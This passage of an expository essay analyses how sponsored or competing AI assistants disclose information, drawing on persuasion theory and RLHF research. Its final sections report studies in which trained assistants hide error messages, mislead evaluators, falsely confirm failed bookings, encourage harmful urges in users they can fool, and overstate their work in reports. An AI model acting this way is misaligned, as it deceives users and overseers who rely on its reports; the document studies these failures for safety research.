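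With three actions, the assistant can gain by asking the patient about her values. Suppose she can take no dose, a low dose or a high dose, and the assistant wants her to take the high one. One patient may care about exactly when a low dose becomes better than none, while this detail makes no difference to another patient. The assistant can offer the first patient this detail in exchange for recommending the high dose slightly too often. The second patient has no reason to accept, so the assistant can use a different rule for her. Candogan and Strack (2021) show in *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents* that with ten kinds of user, a persuader that can't ask may get as little as a tenth of what it could get by asking. The theorem is therefore a weak safeguard for choices with many options, which include most shopping.

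It also covers only answers that she can adjust to her advantage. A user who states her values honestly to be helpful, or whose purchase history reveals them, has lost that freedom. The assistant can then tailor its rule to her values, and in the uniform example her gain drops to zero. This is worse than in Chiba and Hori's cheap-talk model, where telling a biased assistant her values usually left its advice unchanged. It is also the opposite of the medical case, in which a patient who explains what matters to her gets more useful facts. Unlike a loyal assistant, which would use her threshold to decide what to explain, a persuader would use it to work out how little it needs to explain.

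### When she knows something about the facts

*The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019) studies a human whose private knowledge is about the facts instead of her values. A shopping platform wants to sell her a product whose quality s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buying it is worth s − 3/4 to her. If she knows nothing else, the platform announces only whether the quality is above 1/2. The average quality above 1/2 is 3/4, so she buys half the time and gains nothing on average.

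Now suppose she has seen one review, which is favourable with probability s. For customers to follow the same recommendation whether their review was good or bad, the platform would have to recommend only products with a quality above 5/8, and would sell to 37.5 percent of customers. Solving Guo and Shmaya's equations gives a better rule.

| Quality | Who buys |
|---|---|
| below 0.45 | nobody |
| 0.45 to 0.66 | only customers who saw a good review |
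| 0.66 to 0.88 | everyone |
| above 0.88 | only customers who saw a good review |

The platform sends the same vague message for the second and fourth rows, and it sells to about 45 percent of customers. Leaving its best products out of the strong recommendation hardly weakens that recommendation for a customer who has seen a bad review, because she thinks top quality is very unlikely. Adding them to the vague message makes that message much more attractive to a customer who has seen a good review. The qualities at which the pessimist buys form an interval inside the optimist's, and Guo and Shmaya prove that the best rule always has this nested form if higher quality makes good news more likely.

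Asking customers about the review wouldn't help the platform here either. This result is narrower than the theorem about thresholds, though, because some outcomes are possible only if the platform asks, but they aren't the ones it likes best.

The review is worth about 0.004 to her on average, while full disclosure would be worth 0.031. The gain is small, but in Moreno de Barreda's cheap-talk model, having her own source of information made her worse off because it led the adviser to say less. A platform that has to commit to its rule in advance can't cut back what it tells her by enough to leave her worse off than she started.

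### A ceiling on what she can gain

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much a human can learn from a persuader when there are many facts to know. In their model, the state is a string of n bits. Suppose each bit records whether one of n treatments works (1) or fails (0). The human guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI sees the whole string, commits to a disclosure rule, and scores a point each time the human guesses 1, right or wrong.

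Let R₀ be the score she expects from the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any rule that is best for the AI, she scores at most

(n + R₀)/2

Since she can always expect to get at least half the bits right, this is never more than 3/2 of R₀.

If a treatment works and she guesses 1, she and the AI both score. If it fails, either she scores by guessing 0 or the AI scores because she guessed 1. The two scores therefore add up to at most n plus the number of treatments that work, so the more points the AI gets, the fewer are left for her.

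The second step shows that the AI always gets a good number of points. It can draw a second, imaginary string at random from the prior and tell her that the truth is one of the two, without saying which. For each treatment that works in either string, the chance that it really works is at least one half, so she guesses 1. The AI's best rule does at least as well. Together, the two steps give the ceiling.

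The treatment example is the case of a single bit. She guesses right 70 percent of the time without advice, and exactly as often under the 3/7 rule. The same holds for any number of treatments if they are independent. If every combination is at least 95 percent as likely as it would be under independence, she can gain at most 0.05 points per treatment.

She can gain more when the facts are related, because the AI then can't be vague about one without revealing something about another. Yachbes and Tardos construct an example with six bits in which she scores 3.1 without advice and 3.9 with it, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. One of the AI's four messages recommends treatments 1, 4, 5 and 6, and the AI sends it only when 1 and 4 both work and exactly one of 5 and 6 does. She therefore learns the truth about the first four treatments, and guesses that both 5 and 6 work even though she knows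 that one of them fails. If the six treatments had the same individual chances of working but were independent, the AI would score 5.8. Here it scores 5, so it loses the same 0.8 that she gains.

The exact maximum is still unknown, but it lies between 39/31 and 3/2. This maximum is an upper limit on how well things can go for her. The only minimum in this model is R₀, the score she gets by ignoring the AI, despite the word "guarantees" in the title. The model also assumes in her favor that when several rules are equally good for the AI, the AI uses the one that is best for her.

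### Conversations with rules fixed in advance

In all these models, only the assistant commits, and the human sends at most one message. Paes Leme and colleagues study Bayesian conversations, in which both sides commit and take turns speaking. A human could reveal her values a little at a time while the assistant revealed the facts, with each message depending on what the other had said.

The concave envelope still gives the answer, but it must now be taken once for each message. Each message changes only the beliefs about its speaker. The calculation starts with the payoff for every pair of beliefs after the last message and works backwards. For each message, it replaces the payoffs with their concave envelope in one direction, alternating between beliefs about what the assistant knows and beliefs about what the human wants, starting with the former. If each party has only two possible types,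 a computer can do this quickly for any number of messages.

A trusted go-between could sometimes achieve a higher total payoff than a conversation. Both parties would tell it everything, and it would then make one public statement. That statement can depend on both secrets, whereas each message in a conversation can depend only on the speaker's own secret and what the parties have already said. Paes Leme and colleagues give an example in which no conversation does as well.

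Their condition that the party who doesn't decide must never do worse than under silence can work against a human decision maker. In the treatment example with a private, uniform threshold, an assistant whose treatment fails would get 30 percent acceptance by staying silent and none by telling the truth, so the condition rules out full disclosure. If only the assistant speaks, the condition rules out every informative message, because any such message must sometimes lower her belief that the treatment works below 0.3. This protection makes sense for a buyer who hides what he would pay, but it makes much less sense for an assistant with bad news about its sponsor's product.

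### Whether fixed weights are a commitment

All of this assumes that the assistant can commit to a rule for what it tells the human. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of people and organisations that can make such commitments. Researchers register the design of a drug trial before they enrol any patients, and a school announces its grading policy before it marks any exams. Both fix the rule before they know the facts, and outsiders can find out what it is.

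A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, numbers that its developer sets during training and that normally stay the same between conversations. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats training as a point at which designers can commit, and warns that they could use it to make a model seem trustworthy instead of encouraging users to keep a critical distance. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue instead that cheap talk is the better description, because a model gives its advice after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify.

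Each view accounts for half of what commitment requires. The developer chooses the weights before it knows anything about a particular user's case. But the weights only determine how the model responds to its input, which may include hidden instructions from the company that runs the service, retrieved documents and notes about the user. The company can change any of these after it has learned the facts, and it can replace the model overnight. The user also doesn't know the rule the assistant follows. Even if the developer published the weights, she couldn't tell from them how often the assistant recommends treatments that fail.

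Researchers who study persuasion with language models have had to supply the commitment themselves. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the prompts make the sender's rule common knowledge. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, consider commitment in advance unrealistic, so their persuader describes during the conversation what kinds of persuader it might be, such as honest or dishonest, and how each would behave. The listener can then update her beliefs. But this description is cheap talk, since a dishonest persuader can give the same one.

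Under the 3/7 rule, a patient with a threshold of 0.5 is only just willing to accept a recommended treatment, so she refuses if she sees any chance that the assistant is recommending it to everyone. If she is 80 percent sure that the assistant will keep to its announced rule, then to persuade her it has to promise to recommend a failing treatment at most 2/7 of the time. If she is less than 57 percent sure, even a promise of complete honesty won't persuade her. The stricter promise doesn't benefit her, because the chance that the assistant will break it and recommend the treatment to everyone cancels out the improvement.

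She could try to learn the rule from experience, but one person rarely sees enough cases. Under the 3/7 rule, half of the recommended treatments work. If the assistant recommends everything, 30 percent do. An assistant that recommends everything still has a 15 percent chance of being right at least half the time over ten recommendations. Over a hundred, the chance is below 1 in 10,000. An auditor could therefore establish the rule by testing the assistant on a few hundred cases with known outcomes, as long as the assistant has the same hidden instructions as it does with real users and the auditor repeats the test after every update.

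She would need to trust the assistant less if she could check its messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that letting the persuader conceal its results does not change the outcome, provided that everything it does say is verifiable and that she knows which investigation it carried out, because she can then treat missing results as bad news. An assistant that lists every study it searched for and links to the ones it cites comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. If it shows her only the studies it cites, she can verify every claim and still not know what it left out.

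The auditor would also have to report how often the treatments the assistant recommends turn out to work. An assistant that follows the 3/7 rule perfectly would pass any test of whether it keeps its promises, but would still be worth nothing to this patient.

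## Several misaligned assistants competing for one user

A patient with one sponsored assistant may gain nothing from its advice, even if she knows exactly how it decides what to tell her. She can do much better with several assistants that have different sponsors. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that competition can give her what a loyal assistant would, as long as the assistants' aims average out to hers.

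### Aims that average out to hers

Suppose three drug companies each run a medical assistant. Each assistant cares about the patient's health, but it values a sale of its own company's drug as much as 9 points of health. The payoffs for a patient who does best on drug A are as follows.

| She takes | Her benefit | A's assistant | B's assistant | C's assistant | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
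| Drug A | 6 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Drug B | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Drug C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

B's assistant favors B and C's favors C. But the average for each drug is always her own benefit plus 3, because each sale earns a commission for exactly one company. The average therefore ranks the drugs as she would.

The general condition is that her payoff function lies close to the *convex hull* of the assistants' payoff functions, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

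| Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, s) + c − u(a, s) | ≤ ε

for every action a and state s. Here Uᵢ is the payoff of assistant i, u is hers, and ε is the largest mismatch. In the drug example, the weights are 1/3, c is −3 and ε is 0. She doesn't need to know the weights.

The condition could also hold if every developer tried to build a loyal assistant but made random errors, because the errors would cancel out. This may take many assistants. For ten actions, ten states and payoffs between 0 and 1, Collina and colleagues' formula gives 415 assistants with independent errors as enough to be 95 percent sure that ε is at most 0.1. The formula allows for the worst case, so fewer might be enough.

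### Three guarantees

Each company commits to a *conversation rule*, which determines what its assistant says next, given the facts it has and the conversation so far. All the assistants have the same facts, and the patient has her own observations, such as her symptoms. The companies choose their rules at the same time. The patient knows the rules, decides how to talk to the assistants, and then acts. In equilibrium, no company gains by changing only its own rule.

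Collina and colleagues prove three theorems about this game. All of them need the hull condition, and all of them hold in every equilibrium.

| What she does | Further assumption | Her payoff is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to every assistant and responds perfectly | A loyal assistant could teach her which action is best | the pooled-information benchmark − 2ε |
| Talks to every assistant, reports honestly and chooses with some error | Her facts and the assistants' facts overlap | the benchmark − 2ε − losses from error |
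| Tests every assistant and uses only the best one | None | what a loyal assistant would achieve − 2ε |

The assumption in the top row holds whenever an assistant can pass on everything it knows.

In the middle row, the user tells each assistant in every round how good she currently thinks each option is, then chooses with Boltzmann errors. She needs to learn only roughly how good each option is. But her facts must be less useful to her once she has the assistants' facts, a condition called *information substitutes*. This condition fails in the two-treatment example, where neither her preference nor the treatments' effects are useful alone, but together they determine the best choice. So the theorem doesn't cover the simplest case of a human who knows the values and an assistant that knows the consequences.

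It can also take an enormous amount of conversation. With two options, the formula requires about 600 trillion rounds to guarantee that her estimates are within 0.1 of the right values 99 percent of the time. Real conversations may reach that accuracy much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem in the bottom row assumes the least, and its setting resembles how many people and employers choose an assistant, by trying several and subscribing to one.

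### Why some company gains by being loyal

To prove the bottom row, suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, and each kind does best on a different drug. Each drug has an average benefit of 3 if everyone takes it. Company A's assistant tells everyone to take A, and no other assistant offers the patient anything better.

| Outcome | Patient | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
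| Everyone takes A | 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Everyone takes the best drug for them | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If B's company deployed a loyal assistant, the patient would switch to it and the company's payoff would rise from 3 to 9, so the first outcome can't be an equilibrium. Neither can any other outcome in which she gets less than a loyal assistant would give her. Commissions only move between companies, so her switch to a loyal assistant would raise the companies' combined payoff by three times her gain, and at least one of them must gain.

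With unequal weights, the argument uses a weighted total instead. The average can differ from the user's payoff by ε in each of the two outcomes, so the guarantee is weaker by 2ε. The companies only need to care what she does, even if they earn nothing from being chosen.

Consulting several assistants isn't enough if their makers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who gets a payoff of 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor gets 2 if the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 if she convicts an innocent one and nothing if she acquits. The defence lawyer gets 2 if she acquits an innocent defendant, 1 if she acquits a guilty one and nothing if she convicts. The two lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's.

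If each lawyer plans as though the judge heard nobody else, the prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too, which is the largest share that still leads the judge to acquit. The judge averages 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening.

A prosecutor who understood this would reveal the truth. All the guilty defendants would then be convicted instead of half. His payoff would double from 2/3 to 4/3, and the judge's would be 2.

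### Earlier models of competing persuaders

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) conclude that competition among persuaders has, in general, an ambiguous effect on how much information is revealed. A persuader can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. Their main positive result builds on this, showing that if every persuader can produce any kind of evidence, the listener can end up only with beliefs that no persuader wants to refine further.

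In the treatment example, the treatment works for 30 percent of patients, and the patient accepts it if she believes the probability that it will work for her is at least 0.5. An assistant that aims for acceptance gains nothing by telling her more once her belief is 0 or at least 0.5. An assistant that aims for refusal gains nothing by telling her more once her belief is below 0.5 or exactly 1. Both conditions hold only at 0 and 1, so with one assistant of each kind she learns the truth. If both assistants aim for acceptance, her belief may still end up at either 0 or 0.5, as it did with one assistant, and she gains nothing from their advice.

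The result can be very different when each persuader can reveal only some of the facts. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies can each either reveal the quality of their own drug or say nothing. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of being good. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to be good. The table shows each company's share of all consumers.

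| | B says nothing | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A says nothing | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Each company sells more by saying nothing, whatever its rival does, so competing companies reveal nothing. A merged company would reveal everything and raise total sales from 50 to 68 percent of consumers.

Gentzkow and Kamenica find that competition never leaves listeners with strictly less information than collusion if each persuader could alone add any information that all of them could add together. This condition would hold if both companies commissioned outside trials that compared the two drugs. Even then, competition may give listeners different information that is less useful to them.

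Collina and colleagues avoid this problem in the original paper by giving every assistant the same facts. Their follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), allows the facts to differ, but the guarantee then covers only what a loyal assistant could do with facts that the relevant providers share. Competition therefore may not lead a company to reveal its unpublished trial data. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) offers a possible remedy when each persuader sees a different part of the facts. If the listener can commit in advance to a partly random decision rule, she can make truth-telling an equilibrium and still get the highest possible payoff.

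More rivals can also help when each one discloses information only about its own quality. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020), similar persuaders compete for one customer. They disclose more as their number grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many persuaders.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) studies persuaders whose interests are completely opposed. Competition makes them reveal everything in every equilibrium, but only if the listener has a different best action in every state. A patient with three treatments and a thousand possible medical histories can't meet this condition. However, she doesn't need full information, because she can treat histories that call for the same treatment as interchangeable. Collina and colleagues therefore guarantee her payoff rather than full information.

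Gradwohl and colleagues (2022) study a listener who chooses one of several persuaders, as in the bottom row of the table of guarantees. Competition can again force the persuaders to be fully informative. This result assumes that the persuaders are unsure of one another's aims and that each has some chance of being perfectly loyal, neither of which the hull condition requires.

### How well combined models match people

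Collina and colleagues tested whether a combination of language models can match a person better than any single model does. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios in the role of an ordinary person with common sense, and treated its ratings as the human's values. They then created 100 imperfect copies by rewording the prompt. In a second test, they used the average rating real people gave each film as the target, and created the copies with 100 versions of a prompt to rate films like an average viewer.

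On the ethical scenarios, the best weighted combination of all 100 models had a mean squared error 52 percent lower than the best single model's. On the films, it was 71 to 75 percent lower, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. The typical error therefore fell by about 30 percent for ethics and by about half for films. Prompts written from six different viewpoints, such as those of a utilitarian or a fan of action films, gave similar results.

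A simple average of the hundred models did poorly, and on the films it did worse than the best single model. The models seem to have erred in the same direction, since averaging would have removed most of the error if they had erred independently around the right answer. This is a problem for the idea that random mistakes in training will cancel out.

The team also compared nine language models with individual Americans' answers to opinion polls. The best non-negative combination of models consistently matched those answers better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as the team added models.

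These tests show that a good combination exists, but they don't show that competing companies would produce its benefits. They also measure average error, while ε is the worst error over all actions and states. A combination that matches a patient's values on nearly everything could still have a large ε if it is badly wrong about one dangerous drug.

### Simulated competition and the temptation to collude

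To study competition, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria for small payoff tables with up to six assistants. The human's payoff was never below the guarantee and was often well above it. In most cases, going from one assistant to two made a significant difference.

One of the tables shows how competition works step by step. Suppose its three states are equally likely. Each state has a best option worth 0.92 to the human. A safe option is worth 0.78 to her and 0.70 to each of five assistants in every state. Assistants 1, 2 and 3 each value the best option at 0.95 in the state that shares their number and at 0.10 in the other two. Assistants 4 and 5 value it at 0.10 in all three states.

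At first, each assistant recommends whatever suits it. The human does best with assistant 1, which recommends the best option in state 1 and the safe one elsewhere, giving her an average payoff of 0.83. Assistant 2 gets only 0.50 from this. It can get her to switch by recommending the best option in state 2 as well, which raises her payoff to 0.87 and its own to 0.58. That leaves assistant 3 with 0.30, so it offers the best option in all three states. She now gets 0.92, assistant 3 gets 0.38, and no assistant can make her a better offer.

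The first three assistants get 0.38 each and the other two get 0.10. If all five agreed to recommend only the safe option, each would get 0.70 and the user would get 0.78. The theorems assume that companies act separately, so their guarantees do not cover such an agreement.

Collusion would be harmless in the original drug example. The three companies' payoffs add up to three times the patient's benefit plus a constant, so a cartel that maximised its total profit would always recommend the right drug. Collusion becomes dangerous when the companies have a common interest that conflicts with hers, as they do in the safe-option example.

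That table doesn't satisfy the hull condition for every action and state, so competition can work without it. But the ICML conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* reports that while competition consistently helped the simulated user when the condition held, it didn't always help when the condition failed.

### Biases that every provider shares

The drug example leaves out the option of taking nothing. No company earns a commission if the patient takes no drug, so the average of their aims is 3 points too high for every drug relative to taking none. With equal weights, ε is then 1.5, and the guarantee allows her to lose up to 3 points, half the value of the best drug.

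Competition may still reduce this bias, because a company can win patients by pushing unnecessary drugs slightly less often than its rivals. But it has no reason to do so if an industry association pays every assistant the same fee for any drug sold.

Suppose two assistants with such a fee advise the patient about the treatment that works 30 percent of the time. If each independently recommended a failing treatment 3/7 of the time, both would recommend it only 18 percent of the time. By accepting the treatment only when both recommended it, she would gain 0.086, more than half of the 0.15 she would gain from knowing the truth.

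But each assistant could then recommend the treatment more often, and she would still follow the advice. In one equilibrium, when the treatment would fail, each assistant recommends it 65 percent of the time and both recommend it 3/7 of the time. She again gains nothing.

Competition may even make providers more alike. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Raghavan, which found that competing generative models tend to produce similar content, although stronger competition can counteract this. A market with many brands may offer much less variety than it seems to, though similar content doesn't prove that the models have similar aims.

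### When she doesn't know the rules

The proof depends on the patient noticing when a company deploys a better assistant. If she doesn't, the company gains nothing by improving. If she switches only when another assistant would raise her payoff by more than t, the same argument guarantees her a payoff within t or 2ε, whichever is larger, of what a loyal assistant would give her.

Small differences in accuracy take many test cases to detect. If one assistant is right 80 percent of the time and another 90 percent, the user needs to test each on about 70 cases with known answers to have a 95 percent chance of scoring the better one higher. If the second is right 82 percent of the time, she needs about 2,100 such cases for each.

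The effort of testing assistants can stop competition altogether. If the user expects every assistant to be equally bad, she has no reason to test a second one. Companies then gain nothing by improving their assistants, so her expectation turns out to be right. Published comparisons can restore competition because one tester can share the results with millions of users, but the comparisons need to measure what she cares about.

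The user also has to believe that the rules will last. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that cheap talk may become a better model as assistants gain memory and change over time. Under cheap talk, if every assistant babbled and the user ignored them all, none could win her over by starting to tell the truth.

The companies may not find an equilibrium either. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues that computing even one persuader's best response to its rivals is NP-hard in general.

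*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) considers an adviser who can predict what a client's personal AI will recommend but doesn't know whether the client will ask it. Suppose the adviser thinks 60 milligrams is the right dose and expects the AI to recommend 40, and that a patient who asks both will take the average. If he knew she would ask both, he would have to recommend 80 to get her to take 60. If there is an even chance that she asks only him, he minimises his expected squared error by recommending 64. She then takes 64 if she asks only him and 52 if she asks both. Even a loyal adviser gives slightly wrong advice when he doesn't know what else she will hear.

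### One model for everyone or one for each user

The original theorems cover a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. In the follow-up, Collina and colleagues prove that a similar guarantee holds for every user even when users want different things, if providers can use a separate conversation rule for each user. The guarantee also requires that each provider's payoff is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's payoff is close to a non-negative combination of the parts that concern her.

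With a single public model for everyone, the same condition isn't enough. Suppose two users each have 20 options, only one of which is right. The right option is worth 1, and a user who can't tell which it is does best to sit out and get 0.1. Company 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 chooses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 sits out. Company 2 wants the reverse.

A truthful public model would inform both users, and each company would get 1/3. If both companies stay silent, each gets 2/3 and the users get 0.1. With personal rules, company 1 would inform user 1 and company 2 would inform user 2, so both users would get 1.

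Personalisation therefore helps the user here, whereas a single persuader used what it knew about the patient to leave her with no gain. Personal rules also protect existing users when someone with unusual aims joins the market. With a public model, one newcomer can make a provider stop telling everyone the truth.

Even the best combination of models fitted some groups in the poll data consistently worse than others. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were the hardest to match. Depending on how the population was divided, the error for the hardest group was 5 to 20 percent above the average.

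Personal rules also make it harder for a user to find out which assistant is best for her. A published comparison shows how an assistant treated the tester, but the same assistant may follow a different rule with the user, so she would have to run the test cases from her own account.

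## Training an assistant on the approval of people who see only part

In the models so far, each assistant's aims are given. In practice, developers have to instil them, and they do much of this through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare or rate samples of the assistant's work, and a program called a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the assistant to produce work that the reward model rates highly.

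As a protocol, RLHF lets the human say only which of two pieces of work she prefers. She can't explain her values or ask what happened, and she has to judge the work by what she sees. What she sees often depends on the assistant, which may run hundreds of commands and then show her a short report.

### What the ratings measure

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out where such training leads. Let h be everything that happens during a task, and G(h) what it is worth to the human. She sees only a part, o(h), and forms a belief B about the rest. She then rates the work at its average value over everything she thinks may have happened:

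G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | o(h)) G(h′), summed over all possible h′

She makes Boltzmann errors when choosing between two pieces of work, so the reward model can recover G_obs from enough comparisons, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The developer wants the assistant to maximise J, the average of G. Training instead maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, which measures how good the work looks to her. J and J_obs are the same if she sees everything.

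### The hidden error message

In the main example, an assistant installs software and the human sees only a log. Drivers for her graphics card are worth 1 to her, and a working copy of CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the failure by suppressing error messages, because she dislikes not being told. Successes always appear in the log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant either stopped after installing them or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

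Suppose half of all attempts succeed and she finds these two explanations equally likely. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so she rates the silent log at the average, −2. She rates a log with an error message at −4, the value of a reported failure. She therefore rates a hidden failure 2 points higher than a reported one, although it is 1 point worse.

| After the drivers, the assistant | Half succeed: true value | How it looks | One in ten succeeds: true value | How it looks |
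|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When half the attempts succeed, reporting errors is best for her, but training selects the assistant that hides them. If hiding a failure makes her worse off by an extra r, hiding gets better ratings whenever she thinks the chance that silence conceals a failure is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, she has to be more than 83 percent sure that silence conceals a failure before reporting errors gets better ratings. Lang and colleagues trained a simulated assistant on a simulated human's choices, and its behaviour switched at exactly the threshold the formula gives.

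The two right-hand columns show why more suspicion doesn't always help. Only one attempt in ten succeeds here, and she is 90 percent sure that silence conceals a failure. The assistant should stop after the drivers, but that looks very bad to her, so training selects the assistant that tries CUDA anyway and reports any error. No level of suspicion would lead training to select the assistant that stops. Trying CUDA with errors hidden always gets better ratings than stopping, because a success shows up in the log and a failure looks the same as not trying.

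### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing one policy with another, without requiring the assistant to intend anything. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes her overestimate the work more, on average, and gets better ratings. It shows *overjustification* if it makes her underestimate the work less but leaves her with a lower payoff.

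Overjustification can look like good communication. Lang and colleagues describe a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on details of the work would give the adviser a more accurate picture of it but leave no time for planning.

Their theorem applies when what happened fully determines what she sees. Suppose that training selects a policy that isn't truly best, and compare it with a truly best policy that training would reject. The selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on one identity:

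J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side can grow only if the overestimate rises or the underestimate falls. When half the attempts succeed, hiding errors raises the overestimate from 0 to 1.5. When one in ten succeeds, the pointless attempt cuts the underestimate from 5.4 to 0.

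### An assistant that switches the log on

Emmons and colleagues give an example that starts similarly but ends with the opposite behaviour. An assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine, again with an even chance of success, but logging is off by default. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she doesn't run it, because it would be worth −0.5 on average. The best assistant switches logging on first, which reveals its failures to her. She then runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.5.

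This assistant's payoff depends on what actually happens to her, so it gains nothing from a log that makes it look good. It may still hide things, as the assistant with the ten software versions did, but not to improve its ratings. She also knows its policy, because solving an assistance game means choosing both policies together.

Knowing the policy would also be enough to repair RLHF. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the human reasons perfectly and knows the exact policy she is rating. In the CUDA example, she would know that a silent log means a failure and would rate it at −5. Her ratings would then give hiding errors its true value of 3, and training would select honest reporting.

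But her knowledge would have to keep up with the training. Suppose she judges each new version of the assistant by how the last one behaved. After a version that always reports errors, she takes silence to mean the assistant stopped, and rates it at 1. Hiding errors now looks worth 6, so training brings it back.

### Early experiments on misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes people worse at judging a model's output in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from general user preferences and one from judgements specific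 to this task.

| Task | Wrong judgements before training | after | Wrong work accepted before training | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the share of work that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly raised the share that was correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for their wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the higher approval.

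Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code had cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text, and had given the reward model no story text. When they gave both models the full story and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. The newer model also stopped gaming the reward when they cut the stories again, although it then learned very little.

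They repeated only the version with the general reward model, and they used no human evaluators. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but nobody has shown that this explains the programming results. The story experiment now provides little evidence about how RLHF works when developers set it up sensibly. But it illustrates Lang and colleagues' theory, because a judge that hasn't read the story is an extreme case of an evaluator who sees only part.

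### Targeting the users who can be fooled

Ratings can also come from the assistant's own users, and then the assistant knows something about the person who will rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight or something else, and the booking tool returns an error that she can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if there had been no error, or to ask whether she really wanted to travel in such weather.

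In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Targeting works because the chatbot loses no reward from the other 98 percent. An average over all users would barely show the harm, and the trained chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

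The obvious remedies helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three quarters of the data, had little effect on the behaviour but improved the chatbots' scores on those tests. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot.

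The researchers simulated all of these users and chose how they would give ratings, so the experiments don't measure how often real users reward such behaviour. But some of this behaviour has reached the public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattery.

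### What newer agents leave out of their reports

Recent studies have found many reports in which AI agents make their work look better than it is. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents assigned to review sets of files left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of the reports on these incomplete runs either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The runs that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted, so a reader who trusted those reports would have been more likely to overlook defects.

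*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 69.3 percent of the unfaithful claims it found as overstating what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested 100 results each time, so the change had no effect for the user.

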